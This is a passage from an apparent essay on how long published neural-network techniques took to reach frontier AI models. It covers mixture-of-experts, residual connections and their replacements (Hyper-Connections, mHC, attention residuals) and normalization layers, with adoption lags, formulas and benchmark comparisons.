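The 2017 model placed its experts between LSTM layers. The transformer appeared five months later, and researchers turned to studying that instead. Fedus and colleagues, two of whom had built later models of this kind, describe the follow-up work as relatively dormant until GShard and the Switch Transformer, both from Google. In June 2020, GShard replaced feed-forward layers of a transformer with experts and reached 600 billion parameters on a translation task. The Switch Transformer followed in January 2021 with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. It sent each token to just one expert and trained four to seven times faster than comparable dense models on the same hardware.

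Even so, researchers had reasons to doubt that these gains would carry over to a general-purpose model. The 1.6-trillion-parameter model predicted text well for the compute it used but did poorly when fine-tuned on tasks that require reasoning. A team at Meta found in 2021 that experts helped much more on text like the training data than on other text. A 2022 scaling study implied that the benefit would shrink as models grew and disappear once they needed about as much compute to run as a dense model with 900 billion parameters. Fedus and colleagues pointed out that every model in that study was trained on only 130 billion tokens, and that more data might change the conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 was later trained on more than a hundred times as many tokens.

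Google had answered some of these doubts by then. Its GLaM model of December 2021 used 64 fairly large experts per layer instead of thousands of small ones. It outperformed GPT-3 on tests that provided one worked example or none, while using 49 percent fewer operations per token. Another Google model, ST-MoE, from 2022, also did well after further training. Google nevertheless made PaLM, its largest language model of 2022, dense. Lack of awareness can't explain that choice, because the technique's inventors worked at Google. The company's flagship line publicly adopted experts in February 2024, when Google announced Gemini 1.5 as a mixture-of-experts model without giving the number of experts or parameters.

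Other companies adopted mixture-of-experts at about the same time. The French company Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023 with open weights, so anyone could inspect a working example. Mixtral is the only mixture-of-experts model among the 28 up to June 2024 in the table of 53 well-known models, though that table leaves out GLaM and Gemini.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
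|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | December 2023 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

By 2026 mixture-of-experts was the normal choice for large open-weight models. In Raschka's collection, 71 of the year's 93 models use it, including all 28 with at least 500 billion parameters. The largest dense model has 33 billion. Small models are often dense because memory limits them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models released together. The four sizes from 0.9 to 32 billion parameters are dense, and the two larger ones, at 36 and 375 billion, use experts.

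OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, may have been an early use of mixture-of-experts. OpenAI confirmed in its technical report that the model is a transformer but withheld its size and further details of its architecture. The newsletter SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023 that it had about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts per layer, with two active per token. A year after the launch, NVIDIA's chief executive gave a figure of 1.8 trillion for OpenAI's latest model, and the company's slides included a "GPT-MoE-1.8T". These reports agree, but they may share a source, and OpenAI has not confirmed them. In August 2025, it published the design of two smaller open-weight models, both mixtures of experts. If the reports about GPT-4 are right, the first outside adoption came 74 months after the 2017 paper, and OpenAI must have chosen the design about five years after the paper, since it finished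 training the model in August 2022.

### Communication, memory and serving

Experts are spread across different chips because no single chip can store them all. In every mixture-of-experts layer, each chip has to send its tokens to the chips that hold the selected experts, which then send the results back. A dense model has no such exchange, and engineers can plan each chip's work in advance. With a router, they don't know how many tokens a chip will receive until the layer runs.

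DeepSeek-V3 shows how much engineering this can take. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. The links between servers carried 50 gigabytes a second, less than a third of the speed within a server, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1. Without changes, the chips would have spent about half their time waiting. The engineers limited each token to four servers, wrote their own communication code, partly in the chip's low-level instructions, and designed a schedule in which the chips computed on one group of tokens while exchanging another. Nearly all of the communication then overlapped with computation. A lab with an efficient system for dense models would have had to rebuild much of it in this way.

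The finished model also needs a lot of memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up 671 gigabytes, which requires at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes each. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would need about the same arithmetic per token and fit on one chip. The larger memory requirement is acceptable for a company with thousands of users per model, but not for a hobbyist or a phone.

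Serving many users brings back the shrinking batch problem. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Qwen3-235B, a model with 128 experts per layer and eight active, running on 64 NVIDIA chips. Each chip can do 10 quadrillion operations a second but read only 8 trillion bytes, so it must do 1,250 operations per byte read to stay busy. That requires each expert to process about 1,418 tokens at a time. Since each expert receives one token in 16, the system must process almost 23,000 tokens at once. Services that have to respond quickly often reach only a few hundred tokens per expert, so the chips mostly wait for weights to arrive from memory. With very large batches, the bottleneck becomes exchanging tokens, which takes about nine times as long as the arithmetic.

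Communication between chips is still a bottleneck. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated 192 ways of serving Kimi K3, the largest model in the table above, and found that communication took 89 percent of the average time. Kimi (2026) recommends running the model on closely linked groups of at least 64 chips. Such groups were rare in 2017, and they helped make mixture-of-experts practical.

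### Why Meta kept Llama 3 dense

Meta released the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, five months after Gemini 1.5. In its paper, Meta explained that it used a standard dense transformer instead of a mixture of experts to make training as stable as possible. The company knew the technique well, since its researchers had trained a mixture-of-experts model with over a trillion parameters in 2021. But it judged the risk too great for a run of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its largest up to then.

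DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved copy during the training run, which used roughly a twelfth of the compute of Meta's model. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's comparison. DeepSeek ran those tests itself, and they don't isolate the effect of the experts, because the two models also differed in their data and much else. Still, the result considerably weakened the case for caution. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, the first Llama generation with experts.

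DeepSeek had also found another way to prevent routing collapse, which it calls auxiliary-loss-free balancing. Each expert has a bias, a number that the program adds to the expert's score when selecting the top k. After every training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones, by 0.001 for most of the run. If an overloaded expert scores 0.500 for a token and an underused one scores 0.499, one adjustment changes the totals to 0.499 and 0.500, and the token goes to the underused expert. The bias affects only the selection, and the layer still uses the original scores when it adds up the outputs, so the balancing interferes less with what the model is learning.

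The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares the bias with the penalty on a model with 229 billion parameters and 578 billion training tokens. Replacing the penalty with the bias raised the score on a set of programming problems from 40.2 to 46.3 and on school mathematics from 70.7 to 74.5, but lowered the score on a broad knowledge test from 68.3 to 67.2. DeepSeek kept a very small penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text. The bias made experts more attractive, but it can't have been necessary for using them at scale, since Gemini 1.5 and Mixtral came out before DeepSeek published it. Kimi K3 already uses a newer method that sets the balance directly from the distribution of the router's scores and has no step size to tune.

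### Which start date to use

The lag for mixture-of-experts varies more with the start date than with the choice of end date.

| Start | GLaM, December 2021 | Gemini 1.5, February 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991: experts as whole networks | 30 years | 33 years | 33 years |
| January 2017: sparse layer of experts | 59 months | 85 months | 95 months |
| June 2020: sparse layer in a transformer | 18 months | 44 months | 54 months |

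GLaM is arguably the first frontier system to use mixture-of-experts, since its results were competitive with the best of its time, although Google never released it. Gemini 1.5 is the first flagship product confirmed to use the technique. DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest case of adoption outside Google, because earlier models such as Mixtral were well behind the strongest systems and GPT-4's design is unconfirmed.

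January 2017 is the right starting date for judging how slowly labs adopt published techniques. Counting from 1991 measures how long an idea can exist before it becomes useful, but most of those 33 years went into invention. A reader of the 1991 paper could not have built a layer that saves computation, because nobody had described one. Developers seem to agree, since *K2-Horizon* credits its experts to the papers of 2017, 2020 and 2021 and not to Jacobs. Counting from 2020 is narrower and measures how long labs took once someone had shown that the layer works in the kind of network they were already training.

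The same reasoning shortens the lag for LSTMs, though less sharply. Google's LSTM-based voice search came 15 years after the journal version of the forget gate paper, published in 2000, and nine years after the 2006 training method it also used.

### Latent mixture-of-experts in 2026

Latent mixture-of-experts, a recent refinement of the technique, spread much faster. It compresses each token before sending it to the experts. If a token is a list of 4,096 numbers, one matrix reduces it to 1,024. The experts work on the shorter list, and another matrix expands the sum of their outputs to the original length. Each expert is then a quarter of the size, and each message between chips is a quarter as long. The router and any shared experts still use the full list.

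A developer could use the saving to make the model cheaper to run, but Elango and colleagues at NVIDIA recommend using it to have about four times as many experts and about four times as many active ones. Reading weights and exchanging tokens then takes roughly as much work as it did before the compression, while the number of possible combinations of experts grows enormously. The compression has a limit, because below some length the list can no longer hold the information that a task requires.

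*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a direct comparison of ordinary and latent mixture-of-experts models. NVIDIA trained one of each on a trillion tokens, both with about 73 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active. The ordinary model had 128 experts with six active per token, and the latent model had 512 with 22 active. The latent model scored 52.9 percent on a difficult knowledge test, compared with 48.3 for the ordinary model, and 55.1 percent on programming, compared with 52.0. Its gains on the other tests were smaller.

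That white paper, from December 2025, appears to be the first public description. NVIDIA had already chosen the design for its own next models, so its own lag is not very informative. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) documents the first of these, a 120-billion-parameter model released in March 2026, and the 550-billion-parameter Ultra followed in June. The first model from another company to use the design was Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) dates its announcement to 16 July and the release of its weights to 26 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far, and *Kimi K3* (2026) places it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models its developers tested. The lag from publication to outside adoption is therefore seven months. Allowing for training and testing, Moonshot must have settled on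 the design within a few months of the white paper, unless it was already working on something similar.

In October, Meta released an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters, which it presented in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). According to Raschka, its experts work on lists of 4,096 numbers instead of 8,192. Meta had avoided experts altogether two years earlier. In November, Baidu and two smaller projects released three more models with latent experts.

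Seven months is about a twelfth of the time from the 2017 paper to Gemini 1.5, probably mainly because so much was already in place. The 2017 technique had required new distributed software, better links between chips and, as it turned out, a different kind of network around it. By 2026 every large lab that published its designs had a working router, a balancing method and fast communication code. Latent experts need two extra matrices and different dimensions, and they reduce the traffic that was slowing these systems down. NVIDIA had also tested the idea in models with up to 95 billion parameters, large enough for other labs to take seriously.

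Survivorship bias makes the newer technique look somewhat better in this comparison. Latent experts are also still far from being used in most models. The descriptions of six of the 28 models from 2026 with at least 500 billion parameters mention them, and three of those six are versions of Kimi K3.

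## Residual connections: from ResNet to a standard component in under two years

Residual connections spread far faster than LSTMs or mixture-of-experts. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a change to what it receives. Four Microsoft researchers published the technique in December 2015. Google was using it for translation nine months later, and the transformer, published in June 2017, has a residual connection around every attention and feed-forward layer. Since 2024 several companies have tried to replace residual connections, and the first replacement took 19 months to reach a frontier system.

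### Deeper networks that trained worse

By 2015 the leading image-recognition networks had 16 to 30 layers. Adding layers had usually improved results, but past a certain depth it made them worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained ordinary networks with 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories. The 34-layer network made more mistakes even on the images it had trained on, so the cause couldn't be overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones.

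The result is strange because a 34-layer network can do anything an 18-layer one can. Someone could copy the 18 trained layers and set the other 16 to pass their input on unchanged. Training produced neither this solution nor one as good, which suggests that stacked layers have trouble learning to leave their input unchanged.

The remedy was to make doing nothing easy:

y = x + F(x)

F(x) is the output of a block of two or three layers. If a block should pass its input through unchanged, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero. Adding x to F(x) introduces no parameters and takes almost no computation, so the team could compare plain and residual networks of the same size. The table gives the share of held-out images for which the network's top prediction was wrong.

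| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

With residual connections, adding layers improved accuracy again. The team went up to 152 layers, and that network still needed only 11.3 billion operations per image, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG-19, a well-known 19-layer network. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest. The right category was missing from its five best guesses for 3.57 percent of images, compared with 6.66 percent for GoogLeNet, a leading entry from the year before. On CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, a plain network with 110 layers had an error rate above 60 percent, while a residual network of the same depth reached 6.43 percent.

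### Why the gradient survives

The derivative of a residual block's output with respect to its input is 1 + F′(x), whereas a plain block has only F′(x). The 1 matters most over many blocks. Let x₅ be the input to block 5 and x₅₀ the input to block 50. Each block adds its output to the running total, so x₅₀ = x₅ + S, where S is the sum of the outputs of blocks 5 to 49. The gradient that reaches block 5 is then:

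∂Loss/∂x₅ = ∂Loss/∂x₅₀ · (1 + ∂S/∂x₅)

The first term, 1, carries the gradient from block 50 back to block 5 at full strength, no matter how small the weights in between are. The gradient disappears only if the second term is exactly −1, which is unlikely to be true for every example in a batch. An LSTM's cell state carries the gradient in much the same way when its forget gate is fixed at 1.

*Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He et al., 2016) gave this derivation and tested it by weakening the shortcut. If every shortcut multiplies its input by 0.9, the 1 in the formula becomes 0.9⁵⁴, or about 0.003, in a network with 54 blocks. A 110-layer network had an error rate of 6.61 percent with unscaled shortcuts. Halving both the shortcuts and the blocks' outputs raised it to 12.35 percent, and halving only the shortcuts left it above 20 percent.

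The gradient argument probably isn't the whole explanation. In the 2015 paper, the same researchers had argued that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be holding back their plain networks. Those networks used batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network at a reasonable size, and their gradients looked healthy. Training three times as long did not help. Researchers at other organisations adopted residual connections anyway, because they could measure the benefit without knowing where it came from.

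### A forerunner with gates

Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published Highway Networks in May 2015, seven months before ResNet. These networks also have a shortcut around each layer, but with a gate borrowed from the LSTM:

y = T(x) ⊗ H(x) + (1 − T(x)) ⊗ x

H(x) is the layer's ordinary output and T(x) is the gate. When the gate is near 1, it cuts off the shortcut, and the gradient has to go through the layer's weights again.

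In the 2016 comparison, He and colleagues found such gates hard to set up. The 110-layer network failed when the gate's bias started anywhere from 0 to −5, and even the best starting value, −6, gave an error rate of 8.70 percent, against 6.61 for plain addition. He and colleagues were testing their own invention, but whatever their results, the gate made the technique harder to use because it added parameters and a setting to tune. December 2015 is still the better start date for the version that spread, although an engineer could have built something useful from the Highway Networks paper, and counting from that paper would add seven months to every lag for residual connections.

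### From image recognition to the transformer

Microsoft used residual connections in a contest entry released at the same time as its paper, so the first adoption was immediate. Adoption outside Microsoft took two months. In February 2016, a team at Google published Inception-ResNet, which added residual connections to Google's existing Inception design. An ensemble of three such networks and one without residual connections cut the ImageNet error rate to 3.08 percent. The team found that residual connections made training much faster but improved final accuracy only slightly.

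In March the Microsoft team rearranged the block so that nothing altered the running total between additions. The original block set negative numbers to zero after each addition, and the team moved this step onto the branch that computes F. This let them train a network with 1,001 layers. By September, nine months after ResNet was published, residual connections had reached a new task and a different kind of network. Google announced a translation system that used them between most of its LSTM layers. Its developers reported that plain stacks of LSTM layers had worked well up to four layers, barely with six, and very poorly beyond eight.

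Some researchers still doubted that residual connections were necessary. *Xception* (2016), which describes another image network from Google, reports that they clearly helped that network learn faster and better, but warns that the comparison may have been unfair because both versions used settings chosen for the residual one. It also mentions excellent results from a related design without residual connections. The question lost most of its practical importance when the transformer came out in June 2017, 18 months after ResNet, because anyone who adopted the transformer got residual connections with it.

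Residual connections were adopted quickly for several reasons. Adding one changes a single line of a program, from x = layer(x) to x = x + layer(x). The change needed no new chips, and He and colleagues pointed out that common software libraries could already run it. They also published code for the 1,001-layer version with their second paper. The ImageNet contest compared everyone on the same images, so other groups didn't have to rely on a test Microsoft had chosen. Checking the result also took little compute, because the CIFAR-10 experiments ran on two graphics chips and a single pair of training runs showed the difference. Diffusion, verification and integration each took very little time, and image networks were small enough to keep the wait for the next training run short.

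### Hyper-Connections and the instability at 27 billion parameters

An ordinary residual connection gives every layer's output the same weight, 1, in the running total. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, proposed letting the network learn these weights. The team, at ByteDance, also replaced the single running total with several parallel ones, called streams, usually four. If X holds the four streams, one layer changes them as follows:

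X′ = B X + C F(A X)

A contains four numbers that combine the streams into one input for the layer. C contains four numbers that set how much of the layer's output goes to each stream. B is a four-by-four matrix that mixes the streams with one another. With one stream and A, B and C all set to 1, the result is the ordinary residual connection.

ByteDance tested the technique in September 2024 on models with up to 7 billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model of that size learned 1.8 times faster than the same model with ordinary connections, over a run of 500 billion tokens. In a 1-billion-parameter model, one stream was slightly worse than the standard design, four were clearly better, and eight were little better than four. The team saw no sudden jumps in the loss with the version whose weights depend on the input.

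When a DeepSeek team trained a larger model with Hyper-Connections, at 27 billion parameters, the loss did jump at about step 12,000 (Xie, Wei et al., 2025, *mHC*). The mixing matrix B had broken the property that made residual connections work, because each layer multiplies the signal by its own B instead of by 1. If each B amplifies the signal by 14 percent, 60 of them amplify it about 2,600-fold. The team measured amplification that peaked at about 3,000-fold in their model.

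Their remedy, manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC), requires the entries of B to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't amplify the signal. The product of two such matrices has the same property, so the limit holds at any depth. The program approximates such a matrix by making all entries positive and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. Because the result is approximate, the largest amplification was about 1.6 instead of 1. The mHC model scored 51.0 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 48.9 for unconstrained Hyper-Connections and 43.8 for ordinary residual connections.

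Hyper-Connections also slow training. They require very little extra arithmetic, but with four streams the chip has to move about 11 times as much data to and from memory for the residual path. In March 2025, ByteDance tried to reduce this data movement with *Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which split the existing stream into parts instead of widening it, but kept only some of the benefit. DeepSeek kept the four streams, wrote special code for the chips, recomputed some values instead of storing them, and changed the schedule for communication between chips. With these changes, mHC lengthened training by 6.7 percent.

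### From DeepSeek V4 to other developers

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, four months after the mHC paper and 19 months after the first Hyper-Connections paper. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes mHC in both versions, which have 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. The four months are another in-house lag, since training the larger model on 33 trillion tokens takes long enough that DeepSeek must have chosen its design before or around the time it published the technique. The 19 months are an upper limit, since ByteDance may have used Hyper-Connections earlier in a closed model.

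Motif Technologies was the first outside developer to use mHC, in a 314-billion-parameter model released on 21 July, seven months after mHC was published. Motif had to change the published design because a few numbers inside the network grew extremely large, according to *Motif 3* (2026). In DeepSeek's design, the weights in C can be as high as 2, so successive layers can each amplify their output. Motif started training with that limit and gradually lowered it to 1.

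Motif 3 is a borderline frontier system. By the 6ND formula, its pretraining took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of what the larger DeepSeek V4 needed. A stricter standard would date adoption outside DeepSeek to late August, when Raschka records mHC in a 320-billion-parameter GLM model and in Tencent's 770-billion-parameter Hy4, making the lag eight months. However, Tencent's version sets the mixing matrix B to the identity, so the streams don't mix and the manifold constraint has no effect.

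Tencent may have been right to remove the mixing. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026), Zhang, Qin and colleagues compared the variants in November on a model with 15 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active. The loss was 1.678 with ordinary connections, 1.659 with mHC and 1.660 without mixing. In DeepSeek's own ablation, mixing had accounted for 0.022 of a total improvement of 0.027, but DeepSeek had switched mixing on first. Zhang and colleagues found that learned reading and writing weights (A and C) or unconstrained mixing gave about the same quality on their own, so whichever is added first accounts for most of the measured improvement. They also found that mHC lengthened training by 7 to 27 percent, and they reduced this to 2.4 percent at the largest width they tested by removing the mixing and reading the streams less often. DeepSeek has kept changing the design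 too, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists a "Single-Pass" version.

### Attention residuals in Kimi K3

Moonshot AI changed the residual path in another way. In an ordinary transformer, the running total grows as layers add to it, so each new output makes up a smaller share. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced the fixed sum with a weighted average that every layer chooses for itself:

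input to layer l = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, summed over all earlier outputs vᵢ

The weights α are positive and add up to 1. They come from the same kind of matching as in attention, but over earlier layers instead of earlier words. Each layer compares its own learned query with every earlier output for the same token.

Keeping every layer's output takes a lot of memory in a deep model, so Moonshot groups the layers into about eight blocks. It adds outputs in the usual way within a block and applies the weights only between blocks. *Attention Residuals*, an explainer with the same title as the paper, puts the overhead at about 4 percent in training and 2 percent when the model runs. Moonshot compared two 48-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the one with attention residuals did at least as well on every test.

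The paper came out in March 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, again an in-house lag of four months. Two other models followed in November. One has 594 billion parameters and probably comes from Thinking Machines Lab, since it has the same vocabulary size and unusual position encoding as that company's July model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes the other, which is much smaller. Its developers first tested the technique themselves at 5 to 15 billion parameters and found that it reduced loss by about 0.017.

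### Filling a gap and replacing a default

| Technique | Published | First adoption | Outside adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | December 2015 | Microsoft's ImageNet entry: 0 months | Inception-ResNet: 2 months |
| Hyper-Connections | September 2024 | DeepSeek V4: 19 months | DeepSeek V4: 19 months |
| mHC | December 2025 | DeepSeek V4: 4 months | Motif 3: 7 months |
| Attention residuals | March 2026 | Kimi K3: 4 months | 594-billion-parameter model: 8 months |

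For 15 of the 19 months counted for Hyper-Connections, the published technique had a fault that appeared only in larger models. Those 15 months were closer to invention than to adoption, as was the early history of mixture-of-experts. After DeepSeek published a working version, other developers released models that used it about as quickly as Google had added residual connections to its translation system.

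Replacing residual connections was a harder decision than adopting them, though. In 2015 a very deep network barely trained without them, so developers who wanted one risked little by trying them. A developer in 2026 already has a residual path that works. In the 15-billion-parameter test, mHC lowered the loss by about 1 percent, which takes careful, expensive comparisons to detect, and a fault like the one at 27 billion parameters could ruin a training run costing far more than the test. The existing code for moving data between chips also assumes a single residual stream.

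There are also several competing replacements, so developers can reasonably keep standard residual connections for another generation and see which replacement lasts, as most have done. Raschka lists 21 models with at least 500 billion parameters released between 24 April and 23 November 2026. The descriptions of eight mention some form of Hyper-Connections or attention residuals, and five of those are versions of Kimi K3 or Hy4.

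## Normalization layers: batch, layer and RMS normalization

A normalization layer rescales the numbers inside a network so that they stay at a reasonable size from one layer to the next. ResNet and the transformer both depend on normalization layers and residual connections. Researchers have introduced several kinds of normalization layer since 2015. Each needs only a few lines of code, but some took years to reach frontier systems.

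| Technique | Published | First adoption | Later adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | February 2015 | Google's own image network: 0 months | ResNet: 10 months |
| Layer normalization | July 2016 | Transformer: 11 months | GPT-1: 23 months |
| Pre-norm placement | 2017 or 2018 | GPT-2: at most 20 months | GPT-3: at most 35 months |
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | Gopher: 26 months | LLaMA: 40 months |
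| Query-key normalization | October 2020 | ViT-22B: 28 months | Qwen3: 54 months |

### Batch normalization and image networks

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed the first of these layers at Google. It takes one number in the network, such as the response of one image filter, and compares its values across all the examples in a batch:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

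Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance over the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, so it can undo the normalization where that helps.

Google's Inception network needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Batch normalization alone cut this to 13.3 million. With a learning rate five times as high and a few other changes, the normalized network needed only 2.1 million steps, while the original network failed to train at that rate. A combination of six normalized networks then beat the best published ImageNet result, so batch normalization was first adopted in a leading system in the same paper that introduced it. Ten months later, He and colleagues at Microsoft built ResNet with a batch normalization layer after every convolution, the operation that slides a filter over an image.

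Batch normalization suits image networks because each filter produces a value at every location, and the layer can pool these values across all the images in a batch. With 32 images and a 14-by-14 grid of locations, each mean comes from 6,272 values. The network also has a fixed number of layers, so the program can store one average mean and variance per filter for use after training.

Developers adopted batch normalization long before anyone had a settled explanation of why it works. Ioffe and Szegedy credited it with reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in a layer's inputs as the layers before it learn. In May 2018, 29 months after ResNet, which used batch normalization, *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* tested this explanation by adding noise after the normalization layers, so that the inputs shifted more than in a network without normalization. The noisy network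 still trained better than the unnormalized one. The paper proposed instead that normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) called this strong evidence against the original explanation and explored another, that normalization lets training adjust the length and direction of a weight vector separately.

### Layer normalization and the transformer

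Batch statistics are hard to use with sequences because a recurrent network applies the same layer at every position, but the typical values at position 1 may differ from those at position 50. *Batch Normalized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) tried to extend the method to such networks within eight months of batch normalization's publication. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, pointed out that this requires separate statistics for each position, and that there are none for the later positions of a sentence longer than any in training. Small batches are also a problem. If the statistics come from a single value, x equals μ, so the normalized result is always zero.

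Ba and colleagues took the average over the H numbers in one layer instead, for a single example:

μ = (1/H) Σ aᵢ

σ = √((1/H) Σ (aᵢ − μ)²)

yᵢ = gᵢ (aᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ

The network learns g and b. The calculation no longer depends on other examples and is the same during and after training. With layer normalization, a model that matched images with captions reached its best version in 60 percent of the usual time. Ba and colleagues acknowledged that batch normalization still did better in convolutional image networks.

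*On the Origin of Deep Learning* (February 2017) described layer normalization as less influential than batch normalization. The transformer, published four months later, used layer normalization throughout, so everyone who adopted the transformer adopted layer normalization too. This was eleven months after layer normalization was published, but it may not count as outside adoption, because one of the technique's inventors, Geoffrey Hinton, worked partly at Google, where the transformer was developed. OpenAI's GPT-1, released in June 2018, is a clearer case of outside adoption.

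### Where to put the layer

Developers can also change the position of a normalization layer without changing its formula. The 2017 transformer uses post-norm, which normalizes the running total after each addition. Pre-norm normalizes only the copy that enters the attention or feed-forward layer F:

post-norm: x ← Norm(x + F(x))

pre-norm: x ← x + F(Norm(x))

Microsoft's team had cleared the residual path in a similar way in March 2016, before the transformer existed. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) traces pre-norm in transformers to translation systems from 2017 and 2018. GPT-2 used pre-norm in February 2019, at most 20 months after it first became possible. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) described it as "unanimously adopted".

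A year after GPT-2, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) published a detailed analysis, *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, of why post-norm transformers need a warm-up, a period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises gradually from almost zero. They trained a post-norm transformer to translate German into English. Without a warm-up, it scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with about 34 with one. They proved that post-norm produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, so using the full learning rate then can make training unstable. Pre-norm avoids these large gradients, and pre-norm models trained well without a warm-up.

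The formulas show part of the difference. If x and F(x) are equally large and unrelated, their sum is about 1.41 times as large as either, so post-norm divides it by 1.41 and shrinks the gradient along the shortcut by the same factor. Over 24 additions, post-norm shrinks this gradient about 4,100-fold, while pre-norm leaves it unchanged.

*A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes later researchers who disputed this explanation, arguing that the gradients were not the direct cause. They argued that post-norm makes each layer's output a larger share of the total, so small changes to the model's weights shift the final output too much. They stabilized post-norm in another way and got better results than with pre-norm. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that most developers still use pre-norm, accepting slightly worse performance for the sake of stability, although it proved unstable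 in GLM models above 100 billion parameters.

Some recent models mix the two placements. Sebastian Raschka points to OLMo 2, which normalizes F's output before adding it to the total, and Gemma 3, which normalizes both the input and the output of F. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested another mixture, with pre-norm for attention and post-norm for the feed-forward layers. It came second among the modifications they tried at 1.2 billion parameters, but at 3 billion its training broke down in all three runs.

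### RMSNorm: a small saving with a long lag

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that layer normalization works because it controls the size of the numbers, and that subtracting the mean contributes little. They left the subtraction out:

RMS(a) = √((1/n) Σ aᵢ²)

yᵢ = gᵢ aᵢ / RMS(a)

With g set to 1 and b to 0, layer normalization and RMSNorm give different results for the vector (1, 1, 7, 7). Its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 3, so layer normalization gives (−1, −1, 1, 1). Its root mean square is √(100/4) = 5, so RMSNorm gives (0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4). Multiplying the vector by ten changes neither result. Adding 100 to every entry of the original vector leaves the layer normalization result unchanged but changes the RMSNorm result to roughly (0.97, 0.97, 1.03, 1.03). If a vector's mean is zero, the two methods give the same result.

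In a translation transformer, RMSNorm matched layer normalization in quality and cut the time for 1,000 steps by 7 percent, from 248 to 231 seconds. DeepMind used it in Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes Gopher, credits Zhang and Sennrich and appeared 26 months after their paper.

Google may have used the same technique much earlier. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced Google's T5 models in the same month that RMSNorm was published. The T5 models use a simplified layer normalization that only rescales and adds no bias, which is RMSNorm under a different description. If adoption is judged by function rather than name, the lag is zero, probably because two groups had the same idea independently. The T5 team left an ablation of the change for future work.

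Google's later choices show that familiarity with RMSNorm wasn't enough to get it adopted. In February 2021 Narang and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested it in a model with 223 million parameters. It raised training speed from 3.50 to 3.68 steps a second and lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.821. PaLM still used ordinary layer normalization 14 months later, according to the table of 53 models.

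The most likely reason is that developers had little to gain. A saving of a few percent is useful in a large training run but easy to postpone. Unlike residual connections, RMSNorm also did not fix a training problem, since GPT-3 had trained successfully with ordinary layer normalization.

Existing software reduced the incentive further. Chips run normalization through small programs called kernels, and engineers had already written fast ones for layer normalization. A new layer with less arithmetic can be slower than an old one with a better kernel. In Zhang and Sennrich's tests on a recurrent translation network, RMSNorm saved 34 percent of the time with one software library and 11 percent with another. They also warned that their timings for batch normalization were not directly comparable, because it ran on NVIDIA's optimized code.

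Later evidence confirms that the choice between layer normalization and RMSNorm matters little. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) showed that RMSNorm can replace many layer normalizations without changing what the network computes. The method adjusts the weights before the normalization layer so that the layer's inputs always average zero. Switching to RMSNorm then makes a trained model 2 to 12 percent faster.

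### How LLaMA's design became the standard

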